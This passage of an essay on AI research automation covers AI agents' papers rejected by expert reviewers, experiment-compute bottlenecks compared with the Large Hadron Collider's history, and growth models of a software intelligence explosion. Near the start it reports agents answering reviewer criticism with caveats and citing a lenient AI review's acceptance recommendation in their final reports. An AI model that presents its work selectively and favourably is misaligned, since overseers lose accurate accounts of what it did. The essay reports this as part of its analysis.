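They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, the lowest mark possible. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken servers, and the original authors recognised some of the agents' early hypotheses as close to their own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small tests, and built their papers on negative results that the evidence did not support. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

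A subagent that could see only the finished paper and a review form judged each of the agents' drafts, and the agents also sent drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, such as that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. So in these cases, copies could find faults in work by other copies of the same model.

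The AI reviews did not help, because the agents answered serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the research. The reviews listed fatal problems beside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. An ATLAS editorial board can hold a paper back until the team has done more work. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had no such power, and the agent that had written the paper decided how to respond to their objections.

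The most useful corrections came from new experiments. In one run, the agent compared its method with a rival one under the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. In the other, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's conclusion, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

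Nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with different surrounding software. This is a single run, but it fits the evidence that models from rival companies have similar weaknesses. A laboratory could not count on a competitor's model to make up for its own model's bad judgement.

The study covers only two papers, and its graders could have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves with methods they may have preferred, and had co-authored the study. Neither paper was close to acceptance, though, so a modest bias would not have changed the outcome. Ordinary peer review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions.

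The AI reviewers may matter more to a collective than the rejected papers. If copies can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models to produce work that the copies approve of, and progress might be fast. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test would give the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak papers that experts had already judged and the model had not seen in training. Papers don't stay unseen for long once researchers publish them.

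## Does experiment time limit AI researchers as the accelerator limits physicists?

To find out whether a new training method works, an AI agent usually has to train a model with it and wait for the result. Particle physicists have waited much longer for theirs. Only a collider could show whether the Higgs boson existed, and the Large Hadron Collider's research programme began 26 years after the first workshop on the machine. If more physicists could not have shortened that wait, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might not get its results sooner even with a million AI researchers.

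### Which years could more physicists have saved?

Winning approval and designing magnets took the first ten years. Physicists met in Lausanne in March 1984 to discuss putting a proton collider in the tunnel that CERN was building for an electron machine called LEP. The tunnel had room for only one ring of superconducting magnets, so in 1985 Giorgio Brianti of CERN designed a magnet that could steer two beams in opposite directions. In *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general from 1999 to 2003, recalls that after the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, several European governments asked why they should pay for theirs. CERN's governing council approved the collider only in December 1994, and to save money it at first approved a version with a third of the magnets missing. It approved the full version two years later, after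 CERN had raised money from countries such as Japan.

More physicists might have sped up the design of the Large Hadron Collider's magnets, which was far from finished when CERN's council approved the project, but they could not have made governments agree on a budget any sooner. Lyn Evans, who led the project, said in a CERN interview that the laboratory did not have a single working magnet at the time of the approval, although CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* says that prototypes were working in 1994.

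Factory production limited how fast the collider could be built. The collider needed 1,232 large magnets to bend its beams, and in CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), which reprints a talk from several years earlier, Evans says that production of their superconducting cable determined the schedule. According to Maiani, a review found that suppliers could not finish the cable before the end of 2005, even after a Finnish company and a new Swiss plant had joined them. CERN therefore postponed the start from 2005 to 2007. The delay also helped CERN cover a cost increase of about 850 million francs, because two extra years of a constant budget could pay for part of it.

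After that, extra people might have helped. The pipework that carries liquid helium to the magnets did not meet its specification when it arrived, and CERN lost a year making its own. More inspectors might have found the problem at the factory. Nine days after the first beam in September 2008, an electrical joint failed and damaged about fifty magnets, and repairs took 14 months. Evans says his team had estimated a failure risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of the 10,000 joints. If the joints fail independently, the chance of at least one failure was 63 per cent. His team had tested seven of the collider's eight sectors at full energy but ran out of time to test the last, where the joint failed.

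By a generous estimate, a larger workforce could have saved a little over two of the 26 years, plus some of the time spent on magnet design. That may be too high, because the detectors were not always ready for the collider. Maiani remembers that they were behind schedule in 2000, and Evans calls the 2008 accident a blessing for the experiments, whose teams used the delay to calibrate their detectors with cosmic rays.

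### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews about a similar question in AI with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Computing power would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. Each researcher then estimated how long one of their old projects would have taken, and how quickly the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

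| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for a period of ordinary progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
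| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times, which is probably the source of the range that Transformer quoted. If the 900-fold increase were all headcount, λ would be 0.1 for a speed-up of 2 and 0.44 for a speed-up of 20. Part of the increase is speed, which should help more than headcount, so the exponent for headcount alone would be even lower.

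Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue. Copies of an AI researcher could design experiments, write the code and analyse the results much faster, but they would still have to test each change to a model's architecture or training data.

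The researchers disagreed about how much more copies could get out of the same chips. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed them up by 5 per cent, while Researcher 3 said tenfold. The lowest estimate of the speed-up from allocating resources better was 5 per cent, and the highest was 10 to 100 times. One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that copies might be better at finding them.

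Five people from the interviewers' professional networks are a small sample, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They were also guessing about a situation nobody had experienced. But even this optimistic group expected 900 times as much thinking to bring far less than 900 times as much progress.

### Can more thinking replace computing power?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with enough extra thinking. If it is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping unless the number of experiments grows too.

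A standard formula shows how much depends on σ. Suppose that thinking and experiment compute matter equally at first, and that thinking then rises by a factor of L while compute stays fixed. Research effort rises by a factor of

(0.5 + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 900 times the thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 300 times | No limit |
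| 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time |

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) and puts the limit at about 30 times. With 900 times the thinking, the same value gives a tenfold increase, which is within the interviewees' range. This is weak support for that value of σ, because the equal weights are not based on measurement. The table also leaves out duplicated work, which would lower every figure where extra thinking helps.

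Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, one input can probably replace the other easily. Whitfill and Wu estimated that each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with 2.58 per cent more research compute per employee, which makes σ 2.58.

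They then assumed that research requires experiments nearly as large as the company's newest model. Those models grew so fast that an experiment became more expensive relative to an employee, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they could not do without them. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without more large experiments.

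The two estimates are at opposite ends of the table, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year, and their staff numbers did not separate researchers from other employees. For research compute, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption held constant the number of large experiments each company could run, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also doubtful, because if it were correct, allowing for the size of the newest models should not have changed the answer.

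*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes σ is 1 rather than estimating it, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70 per cent of US research spending. Under these assumptions, a 900-fold increase in thinking would raise research effort about 117-fold. But the 70 per cent figure covers all kinds of research, much of which needs far less equipment than AI research does.

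*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty. Computing power and software improved together, so progress that looks like the work of clever researchers may have depended on the extra chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests getting around this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

*TasteVal* (2026) tested how efficiently Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used experiment compute at different amounts of reasoning, and found that efficiency rose as the model reasoned more. In the most extreme version, the agent could not sit idle while an experiment ran until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the same model at its ordinary maximum setting, so it would need about 28 per cent less compute for the same result. The margin of error on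 that ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, however, so there may have been no gain. The total cost was also 53 per cent higher. This is weak evidence that reasoning can replace some compute, but only a laboratory very short of chips would pay the extra cost.

### Steps that have to follow one another

More chips would let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. The number of steps that must follow one another is a project's serial depth. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to a law that describes the effect. If a share s of the work has to be done in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, the project goes faster by a factor of

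1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, ten of them spent on sequential work that can't be divided. A thousand workers could finish the other 90 days' work in about two hours, but the project would still take just over ten days. That is 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers could make it more than 10 times as fast.

| Share of work in sequence | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
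|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

No constant headcount exponent fits this pattern. In the 10 per cent row, λ is 0.72 from one worker to ten, 0.24 from ten to a hundred, and 0.03 from a hundred to a thousand. The exponent falls towards zero, as Trammell expects.

The cycle-reduction runs by Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of s for one kind of AI research. The speed-ups for teams of 3, 7 and 15 workers correspond to serial shares of 10, 5 and 9 per cent. If those shares stayed the same in larger teams, no team could work more than 10 to 20 times as fast as one worker. The shares may include delays from poor coordination that better software could remove.

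The law also fits the interviews, where researchers may have expected different speed-ups because they had different projects in mind. With 900 times as much thinking, a project goes about twice as fast if running experiments took up half of its original time, and about 20 times as fast if it took up a twentieth.

Trammell points out that a single training run has its own serial depth, because many of its calculations have to wait for earlier ones. Faster chips would shorten a run, but more copies of an AI researcher would not.

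A laboratory can sometimes avoid waiting for an experiment's result by running every possible follow-up at the same time. Suppose a project needs ten one-day experiments in a row, and each has two possible outcomes that lead to different next experiments. Running them one at a time takes ten days. Running all the possible experiments at once takes one day, but there are 1,023 of them, so the laboratory uses about a hundred times as much compute to finish ten times as fast. Copies of an AI researcher could easily plan all 1,023, but paying for the compute is harder. Good judgement about which outcomes are likely would reduce that cost more than extra planners would.

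### Where chips differ from a collider

AI researchers can find ways to run their experiments faster on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. A laboratory could then run about 101 such experiments in the time it had needed for 100, and larger savings would allow more.

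Physicists have also used better methods to make up for a less powerful machine, within limits. The cancelled American collider would have had nearly three times the energy of CERN's. Carlo Rubbia, then CERN's director-general, argued that a hundredfold increase in the rate of collisions would make up for part of the difference, because a few collisions are much more energetic than the average. By Maiani's account, this raised the mass of the heaviest particle that CERN's machine might find to between 2.5 and 3 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV), against about 5 TeV for the American one. But engineers first had to build detectors that could cope with so many collisions, whereas an AI laboratory can install a better training program on its existing chips.

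Efficiency gains may not shorten the queue for large experiments, though. If the company uses each improvement to train a more capable model, experiments close to that model's size also need more computing. Whitfill and Wu note that in their second version, the number of large experiments a company can run stays the same no matter how much its algorithms improve. Efficiency gains help only with questions that smaller models can answer.

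Many questions in AI are of that kind. If a result at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the result at full size, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Physicists had no such option with the Higgs boson. In 2000, LEP's experiments recorded a few events that might have come from a Higgs boson with a mass of about 114 GeV, at the top of the machine's range. Maiani estimated that confirming them would take another four or five years of running, and CERN closed LEP to make room for its successor. The particle's mass turned out to be about 125 GeV, so no analysis of LEP's data could have found it.

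Small experiments in AI sometimes mislead as well. One of Forethought's interviewees said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on the small models could have dropped one of the field's most useful methods. Copies would make small experiments more informative only if they were better than people at telling which results carry over to larger models.

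Some work needs very little experiment compute, and the interviewees mentioned writing better prompts, building better software around a model, and fine-tuning, which one of them thought was limited more by talent than by chips. Mathematics needs no instrument, so OpenAI's agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem as fast as they could write. Some of their work still had to happen in sequence, since the agents that found the proof started from the earlier Euler result. Research on how to train better models lies somewhere between mathematics and particle physics in how much experiments limit it, but nobody has measured where.

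AI researchers, unlike physicists, use their instrument's capacity by thinking, because every copy runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would therefore have to run fewer experiments to employ more AI researchers. In Forethought's scenario, the copies have their own chips, so the laboratory doesn't face this choice.

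## What does the comparison change in forecasts of AI takeoff?

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually depend on a loop in which AI researchers improve AI software, and the better software provides more or better AI researchers. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends partly on how much each extra researcher adds, so evidence about large groups can change these forecasts.

### The growth model

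To study this loop by itself, forecasters imagine a software intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers speed up AI progress while the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. The usual model is

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort, λ is the headcount exponent, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. This is Charles Jones's model again, with β equal to 1 − φ. If β is 0.5, each time software quality doubles, the same researchers improve it about 30 per cent more slowly.

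While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in step with A, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Forecasters usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down, or "fizzles".

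Forecasters can't separate λ from β using the history of human research, but they have been able to use it to estimate their ratio, r. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the ratio with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two copies need three months for the six and four copies need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month. The times shrink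 so quickly that software would reach infinite quality after eight months if some physical limit didn't stop it first.

Eth and Davidson based their estimates of r mainly on work by Epoch AI, which had compared improvements in several kinds of software with the number of researchers working on them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
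| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They added a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm has become about 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 per cent a year.

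Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, but they think its figure of 1.4 is too low for modern AI because it covers only the computing needed to train a system. Better use of a finished model might raise r by up to two times, and new abilities might do the same again, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all these improvements happened while researchers were getting more chips every year. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range has 1 near its middle. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

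Their treatment of parallel work is uneven. In their example, two copies always write twice as many papers as one, which amounts to λ = 1. Their definition of r has the same property, since it counts how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, regardless of how many people worked at once. They note that their graph of progress after automation ignores the "stepping on toes" effect.

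They are more cautious about the moment when AI takes over. They expect AI to supply orders of magnitude more thinking than people do, yet guess that software's doubling time would fall from six months to one or two months. If "orders of magnitude" means a hundredfold, this three- to sixfold speed-up corresponds to a λ between 0.24 and 0.39.

Using a low λ for the takeover and λ = 1 afterwards makes the later acceleration too fast. Suppose r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after 81 days. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, r is still 3, but each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last, and the model takes about 230 days. A forecaster could therefore be right that an explosion will happen but expect it to take only about a third as long as it would.

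### If copies have a different exponent

Historical estimates of r are for human researchers. If AI copies work in parallel better or worse than people do, their λ differs, and so does their r.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. People have a λ of 0.5 and an r of 1.2, so β is about 0.42. The other rows keep the same β and change only λ. In every row the first doubling takes a month.

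| Researchers | λ | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as people at working in parallel | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6% shorter | 19 |
| Slightly worse | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1% longer | 11 |
| Much better | 0.75 | 1.8 | 21% shorter | No limit after about five months |

Changing λ from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to turn an explosion into a fizzle, and estimates of λ for people are not nearly precise enough to tell those values apart. Measurements for AI agents range from about zero on EdgeBench to 0.7 on cycle reduction, so they fall on both sides of the threshold. A fizzle can still be fast. Eleven doublings within a year would make software about 2,000 times as good, so an r slightly below 1 doesn't imply a slow takeoff.

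Only some of the differences between copies and people affect λ. If copies saved the 20 per cent of working time that people spend on training, a group would get 25 per cent more done whether it had ten members or a million. Progress would jump once, but r would not change. An advantage or handicap changes λ only if it grows with the size of the group. Duplicated ideas and shared mistakes probably grow this way, because the thousandth copy is more likely than the tenth to repeat something another copy has tried. The ability to put an excellent manager in every position may also matter more as a group grows, which would raise λ.

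The exponent β might also be lower for copies, because they avoid most of Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge. If β fell from 0.42 to 0.35, copies with a λ of 0.4 would have an r of 1.14, which is again high enough for an explosion. Forecasters who use r from human history are in effect assuming that neither exponent changes when AI replaces people, or that the changes cancel out.

### A ceiling on useful effort

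A constant λ leaves out the limit on useful research effort that Trammell proposes. In his model, usable effort is the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount that current parallelisation technology can absorb. If a laboratory has a million copies but can usefully employ only 50,000 with its current tools, doubling the copies adds no usable effort.

He believes a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to organise them, so the historical record would show little sign of the ceiling even if AI were about to reach it. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer guarantee one.

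The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises as technology improves. Trammell describes three cases. If parallelisation technology keeps pace with the growth in research effort, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

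With the values in the table above, λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality also doubles the number of copies. If the ceiling at least doubles too, it never matters. If it rises by between 78 and 100 per cent, progress accelerates more slowly than the usual model predicts. At exactly 78 per cent, the extra usable effort only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth stays steady. Below 78 per cent, progress slows down. In this example, a fairly small difference in how fast the ceiling rises therefore separates the usual forecast from no explosion, and nobody has measured how fast it rises.

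Trammell accepts that the switch from people to copies could raise the ceiling a great deal at once, because copies may be much easier to coordinate. But a single jump only delays the point at which the copies reach the ceiling. Suppose a laboratory starts with 5,000 copies and better tools raise the number it can usefully employ to 500,000. If the number of copies doubles every month and the ceiling doubles every three months, the copies reach the ceiling after ten months, at about five million. After that, usable effort doubles only every three months.

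AI researchers cannot avoid coordination by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), which would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. So somebody has to choose what to try, and choosing well depends on earlier results.

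*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the time between generations of AI. Automation shortens that time, so growth accelerates for a while. But the time is very unlikely to fall to zero, so growth would settle at a faster exponential rate, then slow down as software approached its limits. Takeoff could still be fast even with a minimum time per generation. If that minimum were a month and each generation doubled the quality of software, software could become about 4,000 times as good in a year.

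### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell's proposed experiment with growing groups of agents could use NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, then repeat the test with better coordination tools. The change in that size would show how quickly the ceiling can rise, which measuring λ alone would not.

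He also suggests studying the existing improvements to NanoGPT. If they work independently, different people could have found them at the same time. If each works only because of the ones before it, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger group would have had little advantage.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors made training 33 times as fast over 82 steps. METR's interviews with two of the most active contributors, and a separate estimate by an AI model, both suggested that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person, although the early gains were presumably easier. That is small enough for a laboratory to give the problem to many groups.

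METR also gave the task to six AI models, which started from a record set in March 2026 with a budget of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. The models worked independently, so the test measures how well single agents do but not what a team would add. It also suggests that Trammell's experiment would need a problem on which a single agent can make real progress. If one agent can barely improve a well-optimised program, a hundred agents may fail for the same reason, and their failure would look like a low ceiling on parallel work.

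### Better researchers or more researchers?

The strongest reason to expect faster progress than these ceilings suggest is that copies can become more capable as well as more numerous. Trammell himself lists this as a separate way automation could speed up research. A laboratory that could not make good use of a second million copies might still gain a great deal by replacing the first million with better ones.

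Forecasters disagree about whether a headcount model can represent gains in ability at all. In a later Forethought forecast, Davidson converted such gains into an equivalent number of extra copies. A reader objected, in a discussion with him, that the data come from adding human researchers and provide almost no evidence about researchers who are better than any human. The reader argued that after a few months of an intelligence explosion, the best AI might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could match. They imagined a person who had memorised and understood the whole internet. Such a person might find many ideas easy that everyone before had found almost impossible, so past evidence that ideas get harder to find would not apply to them.

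Davidson agreed that greater ability would probably bring most of the progress, partly because a laboratory with so many copies would gain little from adding more. He defended the conversion by starting with small differences in ability. If a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average is worth three average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, then λ is about 0.37. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, a researcher who speeds up progress tenfold is worth about 500 average ones.

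Davidson accepted that 500 average researchers could not replace such a person, and that his model assumes extra copies go on helping without limit, which he considers extremely unrealistic. He hopes that the two errors roughly cancel. They might, if research output keeps rising with ability at the same rate once AI passes the human range, but no data exist for that range. The reader's example suggests that the rate could increase, and Davidson thought that comparing the very best human researchers with the next best might show some sign of this.

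His own figures show how uncertain the value of ability is. His forecast implied that using ten times as much computing to train a model, or improving the training method by the same amount, would make research four times as fast. When he recalculated this from a survey of AI researchers and another forecaster's estimate, he got only 2.2 times. Those are gains of 52 and 27 per cent per doubling, compared with 41 per cent for doubling the number of copies at λ = 0.5. A laboratory in this position should mostly use better software to train smarter models if the higher figure is right, but if the lower one is right, extra copies are worth more and the limits on parallel work matter a great deal.

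*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason to think that capability gains alone are not enough. Its model compares efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more copies, with capability gains, which let AI do tasks that only people could do before. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, people do the rest, and neither kind of work easily replaces the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Then even unlimited copies could raise research capacity to at most 100 times what the people would achieve alone. If AI learns to do 95 per cent of the tasks, the limit rises to 400 times, but the laboratory gets no extra copies to help it approach that limit. Without efficiency gains the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth.

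This argument treats capability as the range of tasks AI can do, so it doesn't cover a model that does the same tasks with better judgement. Limits on experiments would still constrain such a model.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

So far these arguments have concerned a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether today's models, which still work alongside people, already improve AI enough for the loop to sustain itself. The nine authors include Trammell, Whitfill and Wu. They measure the ability of models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three links in the loop:

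r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software progress).

The loop sustains itself if the product of r and the other two links is above 1. They set r at 1 because the efficiency of training algorithms, staff and computing power have all roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, the last link is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle link then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each extra point.

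For example, a 10 per cent improvement in software adds about 0.62 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort rises by a little under 10 per cent, which is just about enough to produce another 10 per cent improvement. If each point adds less than that, each improvement is smaller than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rate by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. A rate of 15 per cent would have required about a ninefold gain.

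They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures the work of staff, while research effort depends on computing power too, so the true rate is probably below 9 per cent. But the rate appears to be rising, so an average over more than a year could be well below the recent rate.

The conclusion also depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly progress in algorithms, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year. Some of the estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

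| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Scope | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be sustaining itself at 9 per cent a point. If r differs between copies and people, the threshold moves in the same way, so uncertainty about parallel work affects assessments of the present as well as forecasts.

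Cunningham and colleagues also count better copies as more copies. They multiply the computing power used to run AI researchers by a quality factor, and estimate that one ECI point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Copies do only part of the research, so this gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on running them. At r = 1, that share would have to be about half if an ECI point is worth 35 per cent more copies, and essentially all of it if the figure is 16 per cent. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share may still be small if it started very small.

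Even a loop that starts to accelerate may stop early, because AI could greatly improve one part of building models while the rest stays as it is. If training costs come equally from two parts and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times cheaper, and no improvement to that part alone could more than halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check. The agent teams with the best measured returns to headcount were doing that kind of work, so their λ of 0.7 on cycle reduction may not hold for the research that would limit the whole process once the easily checked parts were finished.

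In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link is the one from more capable models to faster research. They ask AI companies for data, including an inexpensive survey of research managers. Each manager would estimate how much more progress their team would make if it doubled only its researchers, only its computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would bring 40 per cent more progress, λ would be about 0.5 for human teams at today's size. Asking the same managers about doubling the number of agents would give the first direct comparison between people and copies inside a laboratory.
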